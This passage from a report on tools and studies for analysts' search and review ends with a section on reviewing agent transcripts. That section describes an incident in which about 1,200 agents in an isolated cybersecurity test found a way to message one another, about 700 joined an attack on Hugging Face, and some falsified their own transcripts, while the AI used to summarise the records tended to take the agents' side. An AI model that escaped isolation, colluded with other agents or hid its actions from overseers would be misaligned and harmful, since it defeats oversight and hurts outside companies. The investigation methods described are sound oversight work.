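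Wall and colleagues accept that random clicking is often the wrong comparison and suggest adjusting it to the person's task. But for a new question, that requires knowing which parts of the collection matter, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. They illustrate the measures with an imaginary car buyer who notices from the display that she has neglected SUVs, but did not test them on real users.

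Other designers have built similar displays. The software in *Left, Right, and Gender* (2021) recolours the chart points a person has already examined and compares that person's choices with the data as a whole. *SuperProvenanceWidgets* (2026) describes a tool that shows an empty box for each filter the user has not touched, and clicking the box takes the user to the filter. The designers hope that people will correct their habits once they can see them. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer who wrote about analysts' biases, doubted that awareness alone was enough. He compared a bias to an optical illusion, which stays convincing even to someone who knows about it. The display in Victoria may have worked because it gave students something to do next, which a warning about bias would not have done.

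### Technology-assisted review

A coverage display leaves the user to decide which of the neglected data deserves attention. Patterson and colleagues suggested a version of their high-profit finder that would help with this choice. The analyst marks good documents while reading, and the program works out what they have in common and looks for more like them. Lawyers and medical researchers use a more developed form of this idea, technology-assisted review, which works as follows:

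1. Reviewers read a starting set of documents, drawn at random or from a query, and mark each one relevant or irrelevant.
2. A program called a classifier learns which words and other features separate the relevant documents from the rest.
3. The classifier scores every unread document and ranks those most like the relevant ones at the top.
4. Reviewers read from the top of the ranking and mark what they read. The classifier learns from the new marks and ranks the remaining documents again.
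5. Reviewers stop when their stopping rule allows it, and may test a sample of the unread documents.

Suppose a collection has 40,000 documents, like the one in the rail lawsuit, and 150 are relevant to a request. The lawyers in that study found 20% of the relevant documents on average, which here would be 30. Suppose that reviewers using a classifier read the 2,000 highest-ranked documents, and these include 120 of the 150. Their recall is 80%, although they read only 5% of the collection. But 1,880 of the documents they read are irrelevant, and reading all 2,000 at a minute each takes 33 hours. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the method can give much higher recall while requiring a lot of reading.

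The classifier also learns new vocabulary from each document a reviewer marks as relevant, including words nobody would have thought to search for. It may still rank documents low if they share few words with any of the marked ones.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested stopping rules in simulated medical reviews. Ranking the documents reduced the reading, but reviewers had to do much of the reading it had saved to make sure of high recall.

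These simulations cannot show whether the software finds more than people do, because they treat people's earlier decisions as correct. If the original reviewers wrongly rejected an abstract, a classifier that ranked it highly would get no credit. A fair comparison needs someone to judge the documents the software and the reviewers disagree on, without knowing which of them selected each one.

The method has another weakness for intelligence analysts. A lawyer usually knows what makes a file relevant, but an analyst may decide what matters too early. If analyst 9 had marked the story from the day after the explosion as good, the classifier would have looked for similar stories and might have returned more early articles that blamed the steering. Wall and colleagues warn that models which learn from people's choices may "simply echo the users' biases back to them". Marking a few documents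 that contradict the current explanation would reduce this risk, but the analyst would have to find them first.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

An analyst can also read widely and still cling to one explanation, so some aids deal with evidence people already have. Cook and Smallman (2008), in *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, considered graphical layouts of evidence as a way to support decisions. The best-known aid of this kind is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a table-based method that Heuer designed to counter confirmation bias.

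The analyst lists all the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then checks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. This table applies the method to the rocket, with + for evidence that fits, − for evidence that conflicts, and 0 for neither.

| Evidence | Software fault | Steering fault | Engine fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This was the first flight of a new design | + | + | + |
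| The nozzles swung over suddenly | + | + | − |
| Both guidance units shut down within half a second | + | − | − |
| The rocket rolled unexpectedly as it climbed | 0 | + | + |
| Evidence that conflicts | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first row fits every explanation, so it cannot help the analyst choose. Heuer calls evidence that does help "diagnostic". The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. The software and steering faults tie with three pluses each, but counting conflicts favours the software fault, because two guidance units are unlikely to fail together when the steering breaks. Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on any one item and notes what future evidence would change it.

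The conclusion here depends entirely on the row about the guidance units. An analyst who had read only the first day's news would not have that row, and the table would show no evidence against a steering fault and more support for it than for a software fault. ACH cannot correct for reports the analyst has not read. It could still widen the search indirectly if writing "software fault" at the top of a column led the analyst to look for evidence about it.

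Critics object that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) gives no clear rule for choosing the explanations or for deciding when evidence conflicts with one, so two analysts could fill in the same table differently. ACH also leaves out how likely each explanation was before the evidence arrived, which can matter a great deal.

### Tests of ACH

In the first test, by Folker in 1999, ACH helped intelligence analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. Both problems had fewer than 20 pieces of evidence. Cheikes and colleagues ran their experiment on the battleship explosion partly to give ACH a harder test, and 12 of their 24 volunteers used an ACH table.

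The researchers arranged the evidence to mislead people at first. The first 30 items favoured the explanations that a crewman had rammed the powder too hard or that the gun captain had planted a device. Later items counted against both. By the end, static electricity had about as much support as the other two explanations and less than half as much evidence against it, according to the researchers' ratings. Someone who followed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) should therefore have moved towards static electricity.

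Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias, but only among volunteers who had never worked as analysts. Volunteers with analyst experience showed little bias without it, so ACH had less to correct. The ACH group also rated each item while reading it, whereas the others rated everything at the end, so immediate rating may have helped as much as the ACH table did. Cheikes and colleagues published the experiment in a journal in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.

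*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a larger test, with a task that had a most likely answer. The researchers randomly assigned 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation to two groups of 25. One group had a half-day of training in ACH and then used it, while the other worked in any way they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts were also told 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and how common each fact was in each tribe. Combining all this correctly gives a 46% chance that he was a Conda and a 31% chance that he was a Dengo.

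| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how much the conclusion depended on single items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Took the size of each tribe into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH made the analysts more systematic but hardly more accurate. Of those who used it, 36% chose the most likely tribe, compared with 33% of those who didn't and the 25% expected from guessing. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 24 percentage points in favour of working without ACH to 29 points in favour of ACH, so the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

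The tribes' sizes may explain part of the result. If we divide each tribe's final probability by its share of the population, the evidence alone supports Acanda and Conda almost equally, at about a third each, so an analyst who ignored the sizes could easily pick the wrong one. ACH has no step for such figures, and nearly everyone who used it left them out. However, 13 analysts in the other group considered the sizes, and their group still did no better.

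The trained analysts did not follow the method closely either. Only five of the 25 based their conclusion on conflicting evidence alone, as ACH requires, and 19 counted supporting evidence too. The researchers judged 16 of the 25 to be consistent in reaching their final conclusion, compared with all 16 of the untrained analysts they could assess.

Other tests have not shown a clear advantage for ACH. Dhami and colleagues describe two studies by Kretz and others in which 27 junior engineers used ACH or one of two other techniques. Those using ACH did not consistently think of more hypotheses or choose better-supported ones. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with 161 people that varied the layout of the table. People whose table had hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns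 were significantly less likely to show confirmation bias. ACH uses the opposite layout, so swapping its rows and columns might improve it.

Governments have continued to recommend the method, including in an American handbook of analytic techniques from 2009 and a British Ministry of Defence guide from 2013. Wall and colleagues call it effective but time-consuming, and say analysts do not always use it. Its supporters argue mainly that it makes people think critically and consider alternatives. The British experiment partly supports this, because the trained analysts paid much more attention to how diagnostic the evidence was.

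Supporters could also object that the tribe problem was unfair to ACH. Dhami and colleagues knew in advance that ACH and the correct calculation can disagree when some explanations start out much more likely than others. Analysts rarely receive exact population figures, and the participants had just learned the method. These objections are good reasons not to conclude that ACH can never improve accuracy, but they are a weaker defence of what agencies do now, because working analysts also get short training and skip steps when they are busy.

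### Working together and second readers

Another person could suggest an explanation or a query that the analyst did not think of. Limited evidence suggests that whether this happens depends on how different the two people are and when they start talking.

Convertino and colleagues gave a shared version of ACH to nine groups of three students working from different places. According to Dhami and colleagues, the early evidence favoured one explanation and later evidence offset this. All the groups showed some confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. Nine groups are too few to establish how large the difference is. All of them used ACH, so the study cannot show whether the method helped.

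Gotz, Zhou and Wen (2006), in *A Study of Information Gathering and Result Processing in Intelligence Analysis*, observed two former government analysts and a researcher investigating fraud at the energy company Enron. They could search about 500,000 real company emails, some computer-generated chat transcripts and the internet. In the first hour each worked alone, starting from a whistleblower's letter. In the second hour they could work together, and the study found less variety in what the participants looked for and how they interpreted it.

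The researchers blamed groupthink, the tendency of members to conform to the group. This is possible, but the second task also began with a diagram of the suspected fraud and evidence that an earlier investigator had supposedly collected. A diagram like that could also narrow the search of someone working alone. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give the same diagram to people working alone and to people working together.

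A different problem the participants mentioned was that information they had dismissed as unrelated often proved important later. They wanted software that would let them search everything they had already retrieved. A second reader might also recover such material, because they would not already have dismissed it.

The rocket study shows roughly how much a second searcher could add. Analyst 2 opened three of the nine high-profit documents and Analyst 7 opened five. Combining their separate results would have given them between five and eight, depending on how many both had opened, but would have taken 146 minutes between them instead of 73.

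Software can help people divide the work. Tory and Sarvghad (2015), in *Exploiting Analysis History to Support Collaborative Data Analysis*, tested a display that showed which columns of a dataset someone had already examined, and in which combinations. People who used it found the unexplored parts faster, identified them more accurately, and covered more of the data overall.

Such a display steers the two searchers apart, so their lists would overlap less. Using that overlap to estimate how much both searchers missed would then give a figure that is much too high. A pair could avoid this by searching separately at first, comparing their lists to estimate what they have missed, and then using the display to divide the rest of the search.

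### Results by aid

The table sets out what the tests found. A dash means that there is no result to report.

| Aid | Test | Effect on breadth | Effect on accuracy or bias | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query critic, high-profit finder, conflict tracker and update finder | Mock-ups only, by Patterson and colleagues | – | – | – |
| Display of unused columns | 20 students in Victoria | 16.6 of 24 columns, compared with 13.6 | – | Same hour for both groups |
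| Shared display of past work | Two user studies by Tory and Sarvghad | Larger overall coverage | People knew better what was unexplored | Less time to find unexplored parts |
| Bias measures from logs | Imaginary example by Wall and colleagues | – | – | – |
| Technology-assisted review with a statistical stopping test | Simulated medical reviews | Missed 95% recall in 1 to 3% of reviews | – | Saved 15 to 17% of the reading |
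| ACH, battleship case | 24 volunteers, tested by Cheikes and colleagues | None possible, since everyone received the same evidence | Less bias, but only in people without analyst experience | Two hours or less, including a tutorial |
| ACH, tribe problem | 50 analysts, tested by Dhami and colleagues | 23 of 25 listed all the evidence they had received, compared with 17 | 36% chose the most likely tribe, compared with 33% | Half a day of training |
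| ACH in groups | Nine groups of students | – | More bias in like-minded groups | – |
| Working together | Three people, observed by Gotz and colleagues | Less variety, though the task also changed | – | One hour for each task |

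## Letting a language model search and read for the analyst

Most of the aids described so far leave the reading to people. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write answers in ordinary sentences, can do some of the searching and reading for them.

Analysts can use a language model in two ways. In the first, the analyst types a question, the software retrieves passages that seem related, and the model writes an answer with links to a few sources. "Deep research" products repeat these steps many times and produce a long report. In the second, the analyst describes what makes a document relevant, and the model labels or scores every document in the collection. The analyst then reads the ones the model accepted. Unlike technology-assisted review, this does not require people to label a training set first.

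### Where the losses move

Each use changes the stage at which a good document is likely to drop out.

| Stage | Ordinary search | Model that answers | Model that labels every document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Nobody stored the report | Same | Same |
| Query | The report uses different words | The software does not retrieve the passage | No loss, if the model covers the whole collection |
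| Choosing documents | The analyst skips a dull title | The model leaves the source out of its answer | The model wrongly rejects the report |
| Briefing | The analyst overlooks a statement | The analyst never sees the statement | The analyst overlooks a statement |

An analyst who receives an answer with five links sees only those five documents, and no longer sees the ones he would once have chosen to skip. Labelling solves a different problem, that of analysts like analyst 8, who had high-profit documents in his list but opened none of them. A model that read every document in the list would not have depended on their titles, though it could still have misjudged them.

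A model can widen a search because it can read far more text than a person and suggest terms or explanations the analyst had not considered. It can also narrow the search because it gives one answer from a few sources, which may satisfy someone who would otherwise have opened several documents. It may also build that answer around the assumptions in the question.

Experiments support parts of both arguments. Models help people find facts quickly, but people often accept the first answer and seldom open the sources. None of the studies below measured how many decisive documents professionals missed when using a system from 2025 or 2026, so the effect on professional work today is uncertain.

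### Fifty reports in thirty minutes

In an early test of this kind, reported in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 14 soldiers to work with AI functions and 15 to work without them. Each had 30 minutes to answer a commander's questions about the April 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun.

About a third of the 50 news reports in the collection were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest were unrelated to it. All 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so searching for those words could not separate the useful reports from the others. The reports also differed on whether the Syrian air force had dropped the gas or had bombed a store of it.

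The AI group could ask a full question and get an answer with the supporting passages. Their software also summarised each report and highlighted names, places and dates. The other group had a search that ranked reports by how often the keywords appeared. Seven experienced military analysts did the same task without AI or a time limit, taking almost four hours on average. The researchers scored the soldiers by how closely they matched these experts.

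The AI group averaged 18.2 points on the written questions, compared with 11.5 for the other group. The clearest gains came on questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the region. The AI group also scored higher on questions that needed longer arguments, but chance could explain those differences. The study included so few soldiers that it could easily have missed a real benefit on those questions.

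The researchers did not count the documents each soldier opened, so the experiment does not show whether the AI widened the search. They suggest that the group without AI got through fewer reports in the time available, but a soldier could score well by copying a correct answer from the AI search without opening any reports.

The AI search always found some passage that could pass for an answer, a weakness that matters for checking. It therefore got two trick questions wrong. One asked what signs there were of a conventional explosion without poison gas, and the other asked which other nations had joined the American air strike that followed. The correct answer to both was that there were none.

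An analyst testing a rival explanation may ask for evidence that the documents do not contain. If the software returns a passage anyway, the rival will seem to have support until the analyst reads the passage closely. Newer models may be better at returning nothing in these cases, and analysts can check this by asking for evidence they know is not there.

The AI group was no more confident than the other soldiers. This is mildly reassuring, because the lawyers who searched the rail files were overconfident. However, both groups of soldiers were short of time and may have known they had not covered all the reports.

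### How many questions people ask

Someone who asks a model one question and accepts the answer has searched more narrowly than the analysts who stayed with one home query, because those analysts opened several documents. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) measured how often people stop after one question. They gave 90 American crowd workers five pairs of cars and asked which car in each pair had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and 51 used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that gave written answers without links.

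People with the model took 1.6 minutes per pair and ran 1.9 queries, compared with 3.4 minutes and 2.5 queries for people without it. They put more into each query, often asking for the whole comparison at once. On the first four pairs they did as well as the others, with about 95% correct compared with 92%.

The researchers chose the fifth pair because the model tended to get it wrong. The model gave one car's cargo space with the rear seats up, which made the roomiest car look the smallest. Of the people using the model, 47% chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

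| Queries on the fifth pair | People | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 30 | 7 |
| Two | 10 | 6 |
| Four or more | 11 | 11 |

Most people who asked only one question and got a wrong answer had pasted the instructions into the search box, much as analyst 9 took his search words from the question about the rocket. Nobody who received a wrong figure asked about it again. The 11 people who asked four or more questions received only correct answers, so their success did not come from catching errors. Dividing the question into parts seems to have prevented the error.

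Warning people that a model's answer is uncertain can lead them to ask more questions. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a second experiment with 120 people. For some of them, the tool coloured a number red when the model had assigned it a probability of 50% or less. On the pair that the model got wrong, 26% of those who saw no colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw red and green. Most people who saw colours asked at least two questions, while most of the others asked one.

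The researchers designed the test so that the model would usually give the wrong figures a low probability. Real errors may not have low probabilities. Colours also mark only what is in an answer, so they cannot reveal a report that the software never retrieved.

People who are browsing may behave differently from people who need one answer. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment on 37,561 *Washington Post* readers who searched the newspaper's archive in October and November 2024. Everyone got the usual list of results, but 10,922 randomly chosen readers also saw, above the list, an AI answer citing up to five articles.

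Readers with AI answers ran 29% more searches. The researchers measured the variety of topics each reader covered with a score that equals 5 for someone who reads equally about five topics. The score rose from 4.58 to 5.55 per reader when they counted each answer as covering the topics of the articles it cited. The difference was no longer significant when they counted only the articles people opened. Readers consumed 18% less article content per search but 6% more in total, because they searched more often.

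Most of the widening was therefore in the answers. Reading about a topic in an answer helps newcomers who don't know what to look for, because they learn that the topic exists, but they haven't checked the claim. An analyst also needs to find more of the evidence on one question, which is different from covering more news topics.

### Questions that lean towards an answer

The wording of questions can narrow a search even when a person asks several. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as student debt, and write a short essay. One group used an ordinary search page, a second used a chat system built on GPT-4, and a third used the same chat system with links to sources. All the systems searched the same balanced set of 47 documents.

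The researchers scored how far each person's queries leaned towards the view they already held. Someone who wrote three queries favouring their own view and two favouring the opposite view scored 20% (60% minus 40%). The average was 1.5% with ordinary search, 15.0% with chat, and 16.2% with chat and links. People wrote longer and more opinionated questions to the chat system, and showing them the sources made no difference.

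People using ordinary search still showed the bias when they chose what to open, clicking on an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that disagreed. Chat users showed more of it in their questions, and perhaps some in their reading, since they spent longer on answers that agreed with them. The essays were equally one-sided in all three groups, but after their searches, chat users favoured a new article that agreed with them over one that did not by a wider margin.

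In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues made some of the chat systems support or oppose the user's opinion. The lean in users' questions was 43% with a supportive system, 16% with a neutral one and 12% with an opposing one, so opposition barely changed what people asked. Opposition may have changed what they wrote, since their essays leaned towards their own view by 16% instead of 35%, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

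Most people who slant their searches toward what they already believe don't do it on purpose. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy. People's existing beliefs correlated weakly but consistently with the search terms they chose (between 0.13 and 0.34). When asked about their motives, about one person in ten or fewer said they were looking for confirmation.

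The wording mattered with a chatbot too. The researchers randomly gave 774 people ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The answers mentioned the other side, but people's opinions still moved in the direction of the phrase. An analyst who asks "Which steering fault destroyed the rocket?" could get a good summary of the early news stories about steering. Asking what explanations reporters and investigators gave, and when, could also turn up the software fault.

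Asking people to search a second time did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs, although that test had only 130 participants. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search roughly halved the gap in opinion between the two wordings.

Changing the chatbot's instructions worked better. In a study of 793 people on whether mental abilities decline with age, one version of a chatbot gave the most relevant answer, and another gave a balanced answer of about the same length with several points of view. People who got the balanced answer ended with different opinions and rated it just as useful. The study did not show that those opinions were more accurate, but it suggests an easy precaution. An analyst's office could set its software to present competing explanations by default, so that analysts don't have to remember to ask for them.

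### What one answer leaves out

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) also tested three AI tools without a user, comparing their output with a published review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern, that covered 102 articles. The tools found many of the articles but missed others, and they found recent ones more often than older ones. They sounded equally confident whether or not their account was accurate, so an analyst could not use their tone to decide when to look further.

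Another test, *DRBench Pro* (2026), scored deep research systems on professional cases. On 24 sampled cases, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 48% for breadth and 58% for depth, and two competitors scored lower on both. An open-source system with a newer model beat o3 Deep Research's overall score, so such results go out of date quickly.

Running the same tool again produces a different selection of papers. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes giving one prompt three times to the deep research products of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the three runs, the products found 81, 66 and 40 different papers, so a single report contained only some of the papers its product could find. An analyst could compare two runs, as two searchers compare their lists, to estimate how much both missed. But both runs probably search the same sources with similar queries, which would make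 the estimate too low.

Searching with a second tool may turn up more new sources than running the first tool again. According to *Answer Bubbles* (2026), only 24 to 25% of the 100 websites that OpenAI's Search GPT drew on most were also among the top 100 in Google's results. The number of links in an answer is a poor guide to how varied its sources are. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared Baidu's and Google's AI summaries for Chinese queries and found that the most visible sources in Baidu's summaries were mainly Baidu's own sites.

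Links help only if people follow them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a study in which people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of Google visits when an AI summary appeared and 15% when none did. It also describes an experiment in which adding references to AI answers increased trust even when the references were wrong.

Shi, Gu and Zhu found in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) that Americans went on to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is rough because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that need no sources, such as drafting letters. But one session can contain several questions, so the rate per question is even lower.

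These figures describe the public, and professionals may check more. Researchers interviewed for *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025) used language models early in a project to learn the background, then checked what they had found with tools such as Google Scholar. Someone who works this way can use the model's suggestions without relying on its choice of sources.

### Researchers who adopted the tools

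The best evidence that models widen what professionals read comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which uses records of 246 million visits to arXiv, a website where scientists post papers. Microsoft added a chat system to its search engine Bing in February 2023, so the researchers compared visitors who came from Bing before and after that date, using visitors from Google as a control.

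After the change, visitors from Bing opened books at a 26% higher rate, and the papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations. This is evidence against the worry that models send everyone to the same famous papers. *The Rise of AI Search* found that AI search linked less often to obscure websites, but both findings can be true because a little-cited paper on arXiv is still on a very well-known site.

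The records show only that a visitor came from Bing, and many visitors presumably used its ordinary search. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore also looked at citations. They used the wording of abstracts to identify scientists who had begun using language models, and compared them with similar scientists who had not. The users were 12% more likely to cite books, and their references were on average about four and a half months newer and 2% less influential.

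These shifts are small, and the researchers do not claim that the models caused them. A scientist whose abstract shows signs of language model use may have used the model only for writing. Newer and less famous references are also not necessarily a fairer sample of the evidence, since a reviewer could cite many obscure papers that all support one view. The data end in June 2024, before deep research products appeared, and the researchers warn that later systems could strengthen or reverse the pattern.

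### Models that label every document

Having a model label every document in a collection is more likely to widen the search, because the model reads each document whatever its keywords or title. But the labels depend on how the analyst describes relevance. An analyst who asked for "reports that explain why the rocket failed" would miss articles about rebuilding the satellites, perhaps all of them. Correcting the description and running the model again is much easier than asking people to reread 2,000 reports, but he could do so only if he noticed that something was missing.

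Whether the model finds most of the relevant documents is a question of recall, and many tests measure something else. *Accelerating Discovery* (2025) describes a tool that discards irrelevant sources for a review of software testing in aviation and reports 90% agreement with researchers. If that is the share of sources on which the tool and the researchers gave the same verdict, recall could be almost anything. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sources are relevant:

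| Tool | Relevant sources accepted | Irrelevant sources accepted | Agreement | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Accepts some of each | 80 | 80 | 90% | 80% |
| Accepts too much | 100 | 100 | 90% | 100% |

The last tool is the safest for an analyst who fears missing something, although half of what it accepts is irrelevant.

*Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) surveyed 34 papers on using language models to find and screen literature. Most were about medicine, where published reviews provide lists of relevant studies to test against. Other fields largely lack such tests, and it is unclear whether the methods work as well there. Lawyers and intelligence analysts would therefore have to measure recall on their own collections.

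When relevant documents are rare, an analyst would learn little from an elusion test unless he read thousands of the rejected documents. He could learn more by testing the model on documents he already knows are relevant. If he finds 50 by other means and the model accepts 45, its recall on documents of that kind is about 90%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 97%. The test will be too easy if he drew on those documents when writing his description of relevance. It will also be too easy if he found all 50 with keywords, because the model may do worse on documents that never use the obvious words, which are the ones he most needs it to find.

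## Reading large bodies of machine output

Language models also produce much of the material that people now have to judge. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It leaves a transcript, the full record of what it wrote and did. The people who run agents have to read the transcripts, or the code and proofs that agents produce, to decide whether the work is sound and whether an agent did anything it should not have.

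Analysts cannot read every document in a large body of machine output. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a test in which nine models each tried 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of more than 10,000 words. At 10,000 words each and 250 words a minute, one person would need 4,260 hours to read them once, or about two years of full-time work.

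### What the human studies predict

The studies of analysts and lawyers suggest that people will open only a small share of the record, as the rocket analysts did when they opened at most 29 of 2,000 reports. They will choose what to open by flags, titles or summaries, and stop when new items look like the ones they have already read. If the items they open are sound, they are likely to assume that the rest are too. They are also likely to miss statements that a later part of the record overturns, as analyst 6 did when he reported that the Cluster programme was over. If all this holds, more faults should get past reviewers as the volume grows.

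Machine output differs from news reports in ways that could ease or worsen these problems. Reviewers often have the complete record, which analysts never do, because the software that runs an agent can save every step. A reviewer can then number the transcripts and read a random sample instead of relying on what a query returns. Reviewers can also run the code or repeat the task, whereas nobody could repeat the rocket launch.

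But reviewers have fewer cues to quality than the rocket analysts, who could judge an article by its date and publisher. A thousand transcripts from one model have the same author and much the same style, whether or not the work is correct. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that AI tools write the titles of code changes in a more uniform format than developers do, so reviewers can probably learn less from a title than they used to.

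Agreement between transcripts from one model is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the runs share the same training and may share the same mistakes. If a model misreads an instruction in one run, it will probably misread it in others. Twenty transcripts that agree are then closer to twenty copies of one article than to twenty sources. The same problem arises when someone uses a model to check its own output.

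### Five bad transcripts among 5,000

Random samples can miss rare faults, just as they miss rare reports. Suppose 5,000 transcripts include five in which the agent did something seriously wrong, and a reviewer reads 100 at random. The reviewer has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the five, by the same calculation as for the rocket reports. The next table adds larger samples and their reading times, at 40 minutes per transcript.

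| Transcripts read | Chance of finding at least one of the five | Hours of reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 67 |
| 500 | 41% | 333 |
| 1,000 | 67% | 667 |
| 2,250 | 95% | 1,500 |

By the rule of three, if a sample of 100 transcripts contains no bad ones, the full set could still contain as many as 150. That may be good enough for someone who wants to know whether an agent often misreports its test results, but not when a single transcript could record an attack on another company.

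### How investigators read the records of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their method.

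OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for words connected with the attack. This search was much like an analyst's home query. But they also had a copy of the main message board, where the agents had left most of their messages. The board gave them a second record of what the agents had done that did not depend on the keyword search.

They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent look for the transcript each one came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 randomly drawn messages that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of them to the 285 transcripts. After allowing for writers the search had failed to recognise, OpenAI and METR estimated the share at roughly 30%.

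The first test was too small to give a precise figure, since 3 out of 15 is compatible with anything from 4% to 48%. But it showed that the keyword search had probably missed most of the activity. The lawyers who searched the rail files never ran a test like this.

The researchers wrote in a draft report that they could be missing important events. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 more transcripts, chosen by one simple search for any agent that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. When the researchers repeated the test with 100 random messages, they traced 99 to an agent in the new set, and 93 of those to the exact action in which the agent wrote the message. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. A sample of 100 does not quite support "well over", because the true share could be as low as about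 95%, but that is still far more than the earlier 30%.

The 1,300 relevant transcripts were too much for anyone to read. METR says most were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Even at a million tokens each, the transcripts would take 65,000 hours to read, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

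The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. They ran it over the whole set 12 times, looking for a different type of behaviour each time, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. In each run, the model listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers read many messages themselves. They also read passages from the transcripts, though an AI agent had usually picked these.

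Delegating the reading produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers also did not have time to read properly. They could not read or use much of the analysis from three of the 12 searches, and they read the analysis from a fourth quickly.

METR also lists mistakes that the researchers caught late. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers thought a recurring code word referred to a project phase and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A search for deception missed that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. The researchers discovered this in follow-up work, and a new search for it led to at least 96 cases, about 7% of the transcripts, but still missed some cases they already knew about.

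Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts may also have distorted the findings. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries could make deceptive behaviour look more innocent. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but doubted that the researchers would have noticed if it had.

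METR believes a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody had that much time, and the researchers could not have investigated the incident on this scale without AI. Their best protection was the random sample of messages, which let them see how much of the record they were missing before they drew firm conclusions from it.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

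The METR researchers were investigating an emergency, but reviewers at a software company face the same shortage of time every day. Programmers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, and a colleague normally reviews each one before it is merged. One study covered 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and about 90% of them carried the company's label for AI-written work.

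The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The next table shows those shares as counts for every 100 pull requests that the company used to handle.

| | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
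| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With some human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but about nine times as many pull requests got no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Automated reviewers made up for part of this, as their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

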